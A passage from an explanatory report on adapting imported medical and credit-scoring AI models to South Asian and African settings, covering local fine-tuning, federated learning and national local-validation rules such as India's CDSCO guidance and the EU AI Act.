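A few hundred local patients made a large difference, but the British data added much less. In Ho Chi Minh City the fine-tuned model beat the new one by 0.043. In Hanoi the new model did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital with a few hundred patients on record might reasonably train both kinds of model and compare them.

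None of the Vietnamese results reached the British level, and more local data might not close the gap. In Britain the model had to distinguish COVID-19 patients from everyone else who came to an emergency department, including people with broken legs. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care, about 70% of them had COVID-19, and most of the others had another serious infection. Blood tests are probably worse at distinguishing COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg.

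The Vietnamese records also contained a haemoglobin value of 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Somebody may have entered a value in grams per decilitre, a unit ten times as large. The team kept such values to test the model on realistic data, but a hospital could check for unit errors before paying for retraining.

### Doctors' notes in Pakistan

Researchers at Oxford and the Shaukat Khanum cancer hospital in Lahore tested fine-tuning on South Asian records, using four medical language models that anyone can download (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*). The models had to mark each mention of a medical problem, test or treatment in doctors' notes. Six clinicians labelled 200 Pakistani notes, and the team used 120 for training, 20 for checking progress and 60 for the final test. The table gives the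 range of F1 scores for the four models.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on American notes | Tested on Pakistani notes |
|---|---|---|
| American notes | 0.84–0.87 | 0.58–0.71 |
| Pakistani notes | 0.42–0.62 | 0.78–0.83 |

After training on 120 local notes, the models scored nearly as well as they had in their original setting. Training took just over an hour on one rented processor, so most of the cost was the clinicians' time. The models tuned in Lahore did poorly on American notes, which suggests that they had learned one hospital's style of note-writing. Another Pakistani hospital would need to test them before using them.

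On the Pakistani notes, the four tuned models had higher overall accuracy (93–95%) than GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model with no local training (91%). GPT-3.5 had a higher F1 than any of them, at 0.91, but that comparison is doubtful because its sensitivity equals its overall accuracy to four decimal places in every test. This suggests that its F1 counted ordinary words that belong to no category, while the tuned models' F1 did not. Newer general-purpose models may do better, so a hospital should try one before asking six clinicians to label notes.

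### How many local examples are enough?

Fetal ultrasound needed the fewest local patients. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) found that their Spanish model reached its best AUC in each of five African countries after fine-tuning on about four to six patients from that country. In Malawi its AUC was 0.992, compared with 0.933 for a model trained only on Malawian patients. The model only had to recognise which part of the body an image showed, which is far easier than diagnosing a disease.

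Other tasks with a visible answer also need few examples. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports that models learning to outline structures in ultrasound images stopped improving after far fewer than 30 local examples. In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a small language model needed 43 to 100 labelled reports to match a human at extracting facts from such reports. For sorting short texts, Iqbal and colleagues found that a trained model needed from about 100 to several thousand examples, depending on the task, to overtake a ready-made commercial one.

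Predicting what will happen to a patient seems to take much more local data, because two patients with the same record can have different outcomes. Quennelle, Malekzadeh-Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating predictive models on EHRs data*, applied an American risk score to 2,980 children who had a heart procedure in Paris. Its AUC for predicting complications was 0.642, compared with 0.752 in the United States. Complications were equally common in both places, at 7.1%, so a prevalence correction would have changed nothing. The team used 70% of the patients to recalculate the weight of each risk factor, which raised the AUC to 0.719. They call this recalibration, but new weights change how patients are ranked by risk, so in effect they trained a new model with the old inputs. The gain is uncertain, because the patients left for testing probably had only about 63 complications.

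Local data can narrow the gap, but no amount is guaranteed to close it. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* describes moving a model from American veterans to nursing-home residents. Accuracy kept improving as more local data was added, though by less and less, and some versions of the model never regained their original accuracy. Evidence from lending is more limited because the test on phone credit in Nigeria and Ghana added so few local customers who had defaulted.

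### Overfitting and lost abilities

A model with millions of weights can memorise a hundred patients, scoring almost perfectly on them and poorly on the next hundred. This is called *overfitting*. Developers reduce the risk by adjusting only part of the model, as Sendra-Balcells and colleagues did with the last four layers, and by stopping when results on a separate group of local patients no longer improve. A hospital without an experienced engineer could also easily make a model worse by choosing the wrong training settings. In the study of clinical reports, making each training step ten times as large cut accuracy from 89.3% to 5.0%.

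Fine-tuning can also erase abilities that the local data don't require. If a clinic's 200 training images include no rare tumours, the training does nothing to preserve the weights used to recognise them, and a local test without rare tumours won't reveal the loss. One precaution is to mix some of the original data into the local set. The ultrasound images from Uganda and Ghana included no views of the chest, so Sendra-Balcells and colleagues used Spanish images for that category.

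New models trained on local data have a similar weakness. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* compared a model from another hospital with models trained on a hospital's own images of bowel growths. The local models were more sensitive to three classes of growth but less sensitive to two that doctors particularly need to find. A hospital replacing an imported model should therefore compare both models on each kind of disease, as well as on each group of patients.

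### Training across hospitals without moving records

Gathering enough records is slow. The team behind *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025) spent over a year collecting 1,835 chest X-rays in Uganda. Several hospitals could pool their data, but privacy rules and the cost of sending large images often prevent it. *Federated learning* lets them train one model together while each keeps its own records. Bhattacharya, Gawali and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Federated Learning in Building a Robust COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification*, describe the steps:

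1. A central server sends the same model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own patients.
3. The hospitals send back the changed weights, without any images or records.
4. The server combines the weights into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats.

The usual way to combine them is an average in which hospitals with more records count for more:

shared weights = Σ (hospital's records / all records) × hospital's weights

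The Tennessee hospital with 905 patients would have about 2% of the influence on such a model. Federated learning would let it take part without handing over its records, but the shared model would still suit the urban hospital best. The Tennessee hospital could then fine-tune that model on its own data, but would face the risks of training on a small sample.

The most impressive result should be interpreted cautiously. *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (2025), by the company Sherpa.ai, reports an AUC of 0.966 for a federated model, compared with 0.644 for models trained at single hospitals. Sherpa.ai sells the software it tested. It also simulated the hospitals by dividing one public set of X-rays unevenly, so the 0.644 figure depends partly on how uneven the division was.

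Real networks are harder to run. When hospitals in the Netherlands and Germany trained a model together for *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), firewalls blocked the direct connection, so the team had to pass the model's weights through a cloud storage service. *Surviving the Edge* (2026) identifies unreliable networks and sites that are often offline as major obstacles in Africa. Weights can also reveal information about the patients whose data trained the model unless the hospitals add further protection.

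A consortium with partners in over 100 countries is building a model for eye images and lets each partner choose how to contribute. According to EMJ's *Over 100 Nations Join Global AI Model to Redefine Bias and Diversity*, some groups train locally and share only the weights, while others contribute records with patients' identities removed. Contributing records suits a clinic that has photographs but no computer powerful enough to train on them.

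## Do local validation requirements close the gaps?

Hospitals and lenders can test a model on their own patients or borrowers and fix the problems they find, but they may not do so. A regulator can require testing by refusing to license a product until its maker provides evidence from *local validation*, a test on people from the place where the model will be used. India has published detailed guidance along these lines, Kenya and Rwanda have begun to regulate medical software, and the European Union has a law that covers both medical devices and credit scores. Nobody appears to have measured whether such a requirement leaves patients or borrowers better off.

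### India's guidance on medical software

The Central Drugs Standard Control Organization (CDSCO), which licenses medical devices in India, issued its final guidance on medical software on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026). CDSCO advised state licensing authorities and companies to refer to the guidance for licence applications.

Much of CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) applies to any medical software, but several provisions of varying strength are relevant to models from abroad.

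| What the maker of an AI product is to do | Wording |
|---|---|
| Disclose the make-up of the training, validation and test data, including demographics and geographic origin | Shall |
| Justify using a model in India if its training or validation took place elsewhere | Shall |
| Give evidence on bias and reliability across sub-populations relevant to India | Shall |
| Show that somebody has evaluated the product in representative populations and clinics | Should |
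| Assess and reduce clinically significant differences between groups, where relevant | Should |
| Add validation on representative Indian populations to evidence from abroad | May |
| Monitor performance, bias and drift after sale | Should |

A maker that followed the "shall" provisions would disclose more than most companies do in the United States, where 95.5% of FDA summaries gave no demographic data. But the Indian disclosures go to the licensing authority, and those provisions don't require the authority to share them with hospitals.

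The provision on Indian validation uses the word "may", so a company with good results from Boston could argue that they apply in Bihar, and CDSCO could accept the argument. However, the company would still need evidence on Indian sub-populations, which is hard to supply without Indian patients. It might offer results from people of Indian descent in London, but those would not cover Indian cameras, clinics or referral rules. Whether the company must run an Indian test could therefore depend on how strict the licensing officer is.

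Even the word "shall" has little legal force in this guidance. According to a notice on its cover, the document is meant to create public awareness and should not be used for legal or professional purposes. CDSCO adds that the guidance reflects current practice and is not a new regulatory control. The binding texts are the Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940 and the Medical Devices Rules of 2017. The guidance may matter more in practice than the notice suggests, because the officers who grant licences under those rules now have a list of things to ask for. Emergo by UL, a consultancy that helps companies register devices, already treats the disclosures as requirements in *India CDSCO Finalizes Guidance on Medical Device Software* (2026).

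How much testing a product needs also depends on whether India has licensed something similar. If it has, the maker compares the two in a table covering their intended use, training data and, where available, sensitivity and specificity. If it hasn't, the maker normally needs permission for a clinical investigation, a study on human participants. CDSCO can waive the investigation if it is satisfied with the safety and performance data and there is "no evidence or theoretical possibility" that the software will behave differently in Indians. Taken literally, this condition would rule out almost every imported model, because a different scanner or disease prevalence could always, in theory, affect how the model performs. CDSCO has not published how its officers interpret the phrase.

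The validation provisions also omit details that determine whether a test can detect a problem. They set no minimum number of patients, list of groups to test or size of gap that would count as a failure. A maker could test 35 ill people from one hospital in Delhi and report an "evaluation in an Indian population". One useful provision goes beyond accuracy and calls for makers to check that staff can use the product under Indian conditions, including local languages, uneven training and poor infrastructure. Similar problems held back the eye-screening software in Thai clinics.

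### A national strategy and a testing platform

India's government launched the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI) at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The strategy recommends that training and validation data represent the people a system will serve and the settings where clinics will use it. It calls for stricter tests of riskier systems, on new patients as they arrive, with separate results for different populations and types of clinic.

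SAHI is not binding. The ministry presents it as a guide for state governments, regulators and companies, and Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026), a government briefing, calls it "recommendatory". One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. ICTworks, a website about technology in poorer countries, warns that this could become an excuse for weak oversight if Indian regulators lack the capacity to sort harmful products from harmless ones. SAHI recommends building that capacity. Medical AI was in wide use years before the guidance. By the ministry's count, doctors had used AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses in more than 282 million online consultations since April 2023.

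The other project is BODH, the Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, which the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur is building with the government's National Health Authority. Developers will be able to train models on it, and regulators to test them, while patients' records stay in the hospitals that hold them. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023) described an earlier platform for this kind of testing. There, a company sends its model to each hospital, which runs it on its own patients' data and returns only the measures of accuracy. BODH will also keep some test data private so that developers can't tune their models to it.

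IIT Kanpur held a hackathon centred on the BODH platform in January 2026, a month before the launch. In May, according to Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026), the National Health Authority was still developing it. Officials then spoke mainly about checking claims under a public insurance scheme that handles nearly 40,000 claims a day, which is a different task from diagnosing disease. The authority's head, Sunil Kumar Barnwal, said that models trained on foreign data might fail in India because diseases, demographics and medical practice differ. Neither partner appears to have published BODH results for any named product.

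Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* reports that Nisheeth Srivastava, who leads the work in Kanpur, expects BODH to replace randomised controlled trials as the default way for outsiders to audit health AI. BODH could cheaply replace some weak accuracy studies, but a test on stored records shows only how often a model agrees with those records. In a Nairobi trial, reviewers judged clinical officers' notes better when the officers had a language model, but the trial couldn't establish that fewer patients had a treatment failure. Stored records would have captured the improvement in the notes but not the inconclusive result for patients.

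The platform will also have the same gaps as India's digital records. A clinic that still works on paper can't take part, and a model from a city hospital may do worst for that clinic's patients. To address this, SAHI recommends collecting data beyond a few well-equipped facilities.

### South Africa, Kenya and other countries

South Africa has the legal power to require local evidence but has not used it. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) explains that a 2015 law gave the country's regulator, SAHPRA, a mandate over medical devices, but that SAHPRA had still not begun to register them. SAHPRA's *Communication to Industry AI Medical devices* (September 2025) sets out its expectations for AI products, but SAHPRA can't deny registration to products that fall short until it starts registering devices.

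Meanwhile, South Africa depends largely on other regulators' decisions. The law firm Deneys writes in *SAHPRA may soon call up medical devices for registration* that SAHPRA doesn't evaluate products locally, so South African companies have to register theirs overseas before selling them at home. A Johannesburg firm that trained a model on South African patients would therefore need approval from a regulator whose population is quite different. SAHPRA's draft *Medical Devices Reliance Guideline* (2025) would formalize this dependence.

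Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, presented a software guideline in slides for IMDRF (2025), an international forum of device regulators. Tools that diagnose illness or guide treatment would face the strictest standards. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) still described the guideline as a draft in April 2026, as did *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) in May. A board official, Dr Wairimu, told The Star (*New rules set for health apps, medical software*, 2026) that AI tools need "data that speaks to the Kenyan population" and training on Kenyans.

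But Kenya has also agreed to rely on the FDA's authorisation for some medical products by December 2026, under a five-year health agreement with the United States (Muchangi, 2025, *Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approval*). The agreement covers diagnostics and "other health-related innovations", which could include AI software. If it does, a product might enter Kenya based on a file that includes no data from Kenyans and doesn't describe the Americans whose data it does include.

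Wairimu's demand for training on Kenyans is also stricter than necessary. The Singapore eye-screening system did well in Zambia without any Zambian training data, while a model that Kenyans trained on Nairobi patients might fail in Turkana. Requiring local test results would allow models like the Singapore system and would also detect a failure in Turkana.

Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) took effect on 11 December 2025, which put Rwanda ahead of Kenya. Nigeria, Pakistan and Bangladesh license medical devices in general and give weight to certificates from other countries' regulators. None of the three appears to have published a rule requiring makers of AI software to test it on local patients.

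### The European rule, and what it means for lenders

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to making the place of use a legal test. Under Article 10, data for high-risk systems must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. The law presumes that a system meets this requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data from that setting. High-risk systems include those that score individuals' credit and medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 for credit scoring and August 2027 for medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both by a year or more.

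The rule covers only the setting in Europe where a model will be used. An Indian company selling an eye model in France would have to consider French patients, but a French company could meet the rule in full and then export the same model to Dhaka without considering patients there. A hospital in Dhaka should therefore treat a European certificate as evidence about how the model performs on European patients.

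No comparable rule covers credit scores in South Asia or Africa. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India published a framework for AI in finance, known as FREE-AI, with 26 recommendations. They include a board-approved AI policy at each institution, audits proportionate to risk, and shared data and computing for building Indian models. The report advises the Reserve Bank and doesn't bind lenders. Its survey of 612 institutions found that about a fifth were using or developing AI, and only about a third of those said they checked their systems for bias, mostly during development. India's general AI guidelines adopted the committee's seven principles in November 2025, and SAHI then adapted them for health.

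The Reserve Bank had made a more concrete proposal in its August 2024 draft on credit models. It asked lenders to have people independent of the developers validate every model, including models from outside vendors. That would help with an imported score, but a single AUC for all borrowers could still hide a group for which the score fails.

African central banks have done less on local validation. The Central Bank of Kenya surveyed its institutions in 2025, found that about half used AI, most often to score credit risk, and said it would write a guidance note. Nigeria's central bank published draft standards that year for software that detects money laundering, including AI tools. The Bank of Ghana began taking applications for digital-lending licences in November 2025. None of the three appears to require a lender to test a credit score on local borrowers before using it.

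Even without a rule, lenders have a reason to test their scoring models, because inaccurate credit scores lose them money within months. That incentive protects lenders more than it protects applicants like Ruth, the reliable borrower with no record. A rule would therefore do the most good if it required lenders to examine their refusals, perhaps by approving some applicants at random, as the Nigerian digital lender did.

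### From a rule to better care

A local validation rule helps patients only if someone runs the test, includes enough people to detect a gap, and then fixes the gap or chooses another product. That change must also improve patients' outcomes. There is evidence for some of these steps, but most of it comes from places without such a rule.

Many hospitals don't test for differences between groups even when they can. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. These hospitals have more staff and better records than most in Lagos or Lahore. A legal duty would probably raise the figures, although a company can satisfy a regulator without publishing anything a buyer could use. In a 2021 study, Kicky van Leeuwen and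 colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 radiology products that had European approval.

In an Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues compared three AI products for eye screening in public health care. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% and specificity from 14% to 96%. A product with a specificity of 14% would refer 86 of every 100 people without the disease to a specialist. Without test results like these, a buyer relying on a brochure might have chosen that product.

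The team then used the best product at a community health centre. It had the highest specificity (96%), but its sensitivity was only 68%, so it would miss more cases than the most sensitive product. At the health centre, its sensitivity was 99.6% for any diabetic eye disease and 79% for disease that needed referral. The software alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, and the patients, the photographs or the definition of a case had probably changed. The study therefore supports testing as a way to reject bad products, but is weaker evidence that the chosen one works well.

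Developers sometimes fix the problems a test finds. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), an essay by Rennie Naidoo, describes an American program that chose patients for extra care. It used past spending to measure need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system had spent less. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who discovered this in 2019, worked with the program's maker on a version that also predicted illness. The new version cut their measure of bias by 84% on stored records. But the fix took an outside team with access to the data, and the 84% figure doesn't measure how many patients later got better care.

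A rough calculation shows how gaps can be missed or left unrepaired at each step. Imagine 100 products, each with a sensitivity of 90% in one group and 80% in another. Suppose that hospitals check 44 of them for bias without a rule, as in the American survey, and 90 with one. A test with 138 ill people in each group has about a 65% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and a test with 300 in each has about a 93% chance. Suppose also that makers repair 70% of the gaps found, which is a guess.

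| | Products tested | Gaps found | Gaps repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, 138 ill people per group | 44 | 29 | 20 |
| Rule, 138 ill people per group | 90 | 59 | 41 |
| Rule, 300 ill people per group | 90 | 84 | 59 |

Under these assumptions, the rule doubles the number of repairs, and a minimum sample size adds nearly as many again. India's guidance has no such minimum. Even in the bottom row, 41 products still have a gap.

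The evidence is thinnest on whether AI devices improve patients' health. Of the 1,357 that the FDA had cleared, only three had been tested on patient-centred outcomes, such as survival, symptoms or quality of life, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The other 1,354 may still help people, and many do narrow jobs, such as measuring an organ or sharpening an image, that don't warrant a survival trial. But a country that relies on FDA clearance usually gets no evidence about patients' health, even though the FDA is one of the world's best-funded regulators.

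No published study appears to compare patients' health before and after a country introduced a local validation requirement. India's guidance was less than five months old in early December 2026, too recent for such a comparison.

### Cost, delay and small markets

Companies can object that every extra test costs money and keeps a useful product from patients. Emergo by UL plays down the burden in India, finding that its requirements are similar to those in other markets. That is plausible for the paperwork, since a company can reuse most of its existing file. But a study of Indian patients would cost extra, and CDSCO has left it optional.

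Local validation costs the most per person in small countries. Suppose a validation test costs $100,000. In a country that screens two million people a year, this adds five cents per person in the first year. In one that screens 20,000, it adds $5, which may be more than the vendor charges. The vendor could decide not to enter the smaller country, and patients there would go without a product that might have worked.

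Some evidence from Europe suggests that stricter regulation can make companies less willing to launch products in a market. After the European Union tightened its general rules for medical devices, the industry association MedTech Europe surveyed its members in 2022, and about half said they were giving Europe lower priority when launching new products. The association had an interest in showing harm, and the rules demanded much more than local validation. But Europe is a far larger market than Malawi, so a small country should take seriously the risk that companies will launch elsewhere.

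Small countries can share the cost. If ten countries of the same size accepted one $100,000 study, the extra cost would fall to 50 cents a person. They can also match the test to the risk, as SAHI recommends. A program that only sorts appointment requests doesn't need the same study as a cancer detector. Countries can limit delay more easily if they let clinics start using a product while testing continues, with staff checking a sample of its results.

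### Tests against a poor standard

A local validation requirement can produce misleading results if the local reference standard is weak. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the reference standard is a local doctor who correctly diagnoses 90 of them and wrongly diagnoses 45 of the 900 healthy people. A perfect model would flag exactly the 100 people who have the disease. It would agree with only 90 of the doctor's 135 positive diagnoses, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%, and the regulator might reject it.

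A validation test can also pass a program that it should fail. A test that measured need by spending would have passed the American program that underrated Black patients' need, because the program predicted spending well.

SAHI asks for "appropriate reference standards or current best practices", which leaves the choice of standard open. For tuberculosis, a laboratory test solves this. For conditions without such a test, a regulator could ask for a panel of specialists to judge a few hundred cases independently and report how often they agree. This costs more per patient, but a small study with reliable diagnoses is more useful than a large one that repeats a single doctor's errors. A country with too few specialists could send anonymized images to a panel elsewhere in the region.

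### Updates after the test

A licence describes the version the maker tested, which the maker may replace within months. India's guidance covers these updates more thoroughly than it covers the original test. Makers need approval for major changes, such as a new type of input, a new medical claim or a version that affects safety or effectiveness, but only have to notify the authority of minor ones. They may also file an *algorithm change protocol*, a plan for retraining the model, testing the new version and going back to the old one if it fails.

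The weakness is that someone has to know whether an update affects performance before classifying it. A maker who looks only at the AUC could honestly report a minor change when an update has halved every score and made a clinic's old threshold far too high. The guidance also counts "performance re-tuning within validated ranges" as minor. This could help, because it may let a maker adjust a threshold for one district without a new application, as long as its earlier tests covered that range.

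Reports of harm won't close the gap. The guidance gives licence holders 15 days to tell the authority about a suspected unexpected serious adverse event, which suits an obvious failure such as a pacemaker stopping. But when screening software misses a tumour, the patient goes home with a normal result, and if the cancer appears two years later, few people would think to blame the software.

### A weak model where there is no specialist

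Much of South Asia and Africa has too few specialists, and a model that has lost some accuracy may still do better than a health worker with no help. In that case, a strict validation test could harm patients by keeping the model out of use. The number of people affected could be large. Naidoo's essay cites a South African programme that had screened more than 450,000 people by December 2024 with AI-assisted X-rays in 33 mobile clinics.

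The argument is right that a regulator should compare a model with the care patients get now, not with the model's results in Boston. But that doesn't mean any model is better than none. Suppose 1,000 people visit a rural clinic, 100 of them have a disease, and the nearest hospital has 200 appointments for the clinic's patients. If more than 200 people need an appointment, the hospital chooses among them at random.

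| Who decides on referral | Sensitivity | Specificity | People referred | Ill people the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse | 40% | 90% | 130 | 40 |
| A weakened model | 70% | 80% | 250 | 56 |
| A model that flags nearly everyone | 80% | 14% | 854 | 19 |

The weakened model does better than the nurse, even though it refers too many people. The last model detects the most illness of the three but helps the fewest patients, because healthy people take most of the appointments. Its specificity is the lowest that Duggal and colleagues measured in India, and the other numbers are invented. Still, a district with few specialists is also likely to have few appointments, so false alarms do more harm there than in a city.

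Existing measurements don't show which case is more common. A Google model detected more tuberculosis in Lusaka than radiologists did, while a language model's advice in Kano hardly changed the rate of errors that physicians found in health workers' plans. In lower-middle-income countries as a group, approved models scored 5.5 points below clinicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Scarcity is a good reason to accept a lower standard, but a test is still the only way to find out whether a model meets it. That test has to record what health workers do without the model, which most accuracy studies leave out.

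A shortage of specialists also removes a safeguard. A radiologist in a city hospital may notice that the software has missed a fracture, but in a clinic with no radiologist, the software's answer is often final. Places with few specialists have the strongest case for accepting an imperfect model, but staff there are also the least likely to discover its mistakes.

### Other ways to organise the testing

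A country doesn't have to choose between a national test before licensing and no test at all. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Cost to a small country | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital tests regularly | High | Faults at that hospital, including after updates | Gaps in small groups |
| Countries in a region share a test | Moderate | Poor products and gaps in larger groups | Faults at hospitals outside the test |
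| The country relies on a foreign regulator | Low | Bad engineering and weak security | Loss of accuracy on local people |
| Clinics log results after installation | Low | Sudden changes | Missed cases, unless staff follow some people up |

Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that a model's success at one outside hospital is little evidence of how it will do at the next, so each hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The differences between countries, scanners and software versions in tuberculosis screening support their view. However, a small clinic may have too few patients for a reliable test. Brant, Yin and colleagues checked Google's eye-screening software after it was installed in Tamil Nadu by examining roughly 1% of the photographs, as they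 report in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). That worked because the network had screened hundreds of thousands of people. If a clinic screens 10,000 people a year and 5% have the disease, a 1% sample contains about five ill people. Even if the software found all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 48%.

Sharing a test solves the problem of numbers. WHO already does this for tuberculosis software, and platforms such as BODH could do it for other diseases without moving records across borders. In Africa, the Africa Medical Devices Forum, which Wairimu chairs, could become the institution that does this. So far it trains regulators and recruits experts to help align national rules, but it doesn't test products. A regional test should publish results for each country, because a good average can hide poor results in a country like Tanzania,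 where none of the tuberculosis products met the target.

Relying on another regulator's approval is the cheapest option, and WHO encourages it for authorities with limited resources. It makes more sense for a drug or a scanner than for a model, because a pill's contents are the same in every country but a model's accuracy depends partly on the patients and equipment where it is used. A regulator could accept the FDA's judgement on a product's engineering and security, and spend its own money on testing accuracy locally.

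Logging takes little work because the software can do most of it. A useful log records the software version, the score, any image the software rejected, the camera and what staff did next. In the clinic with 1,000 visitors, a log would show within days that referrals had fallen after the update that halved every score, but not whether disease had become rarer or the software had started to miss it.

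To tell those apart, staff can give the reference test to a random 200 of the people the software clears. Before the update they would find about three ill people among the 200, and afterwards about seven, a difference that could be due to chance. After four such rounds the totals would be about 12 and 29, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The clinic would have paid for 800 extra tests and found some of the ill patients the software had sent home.
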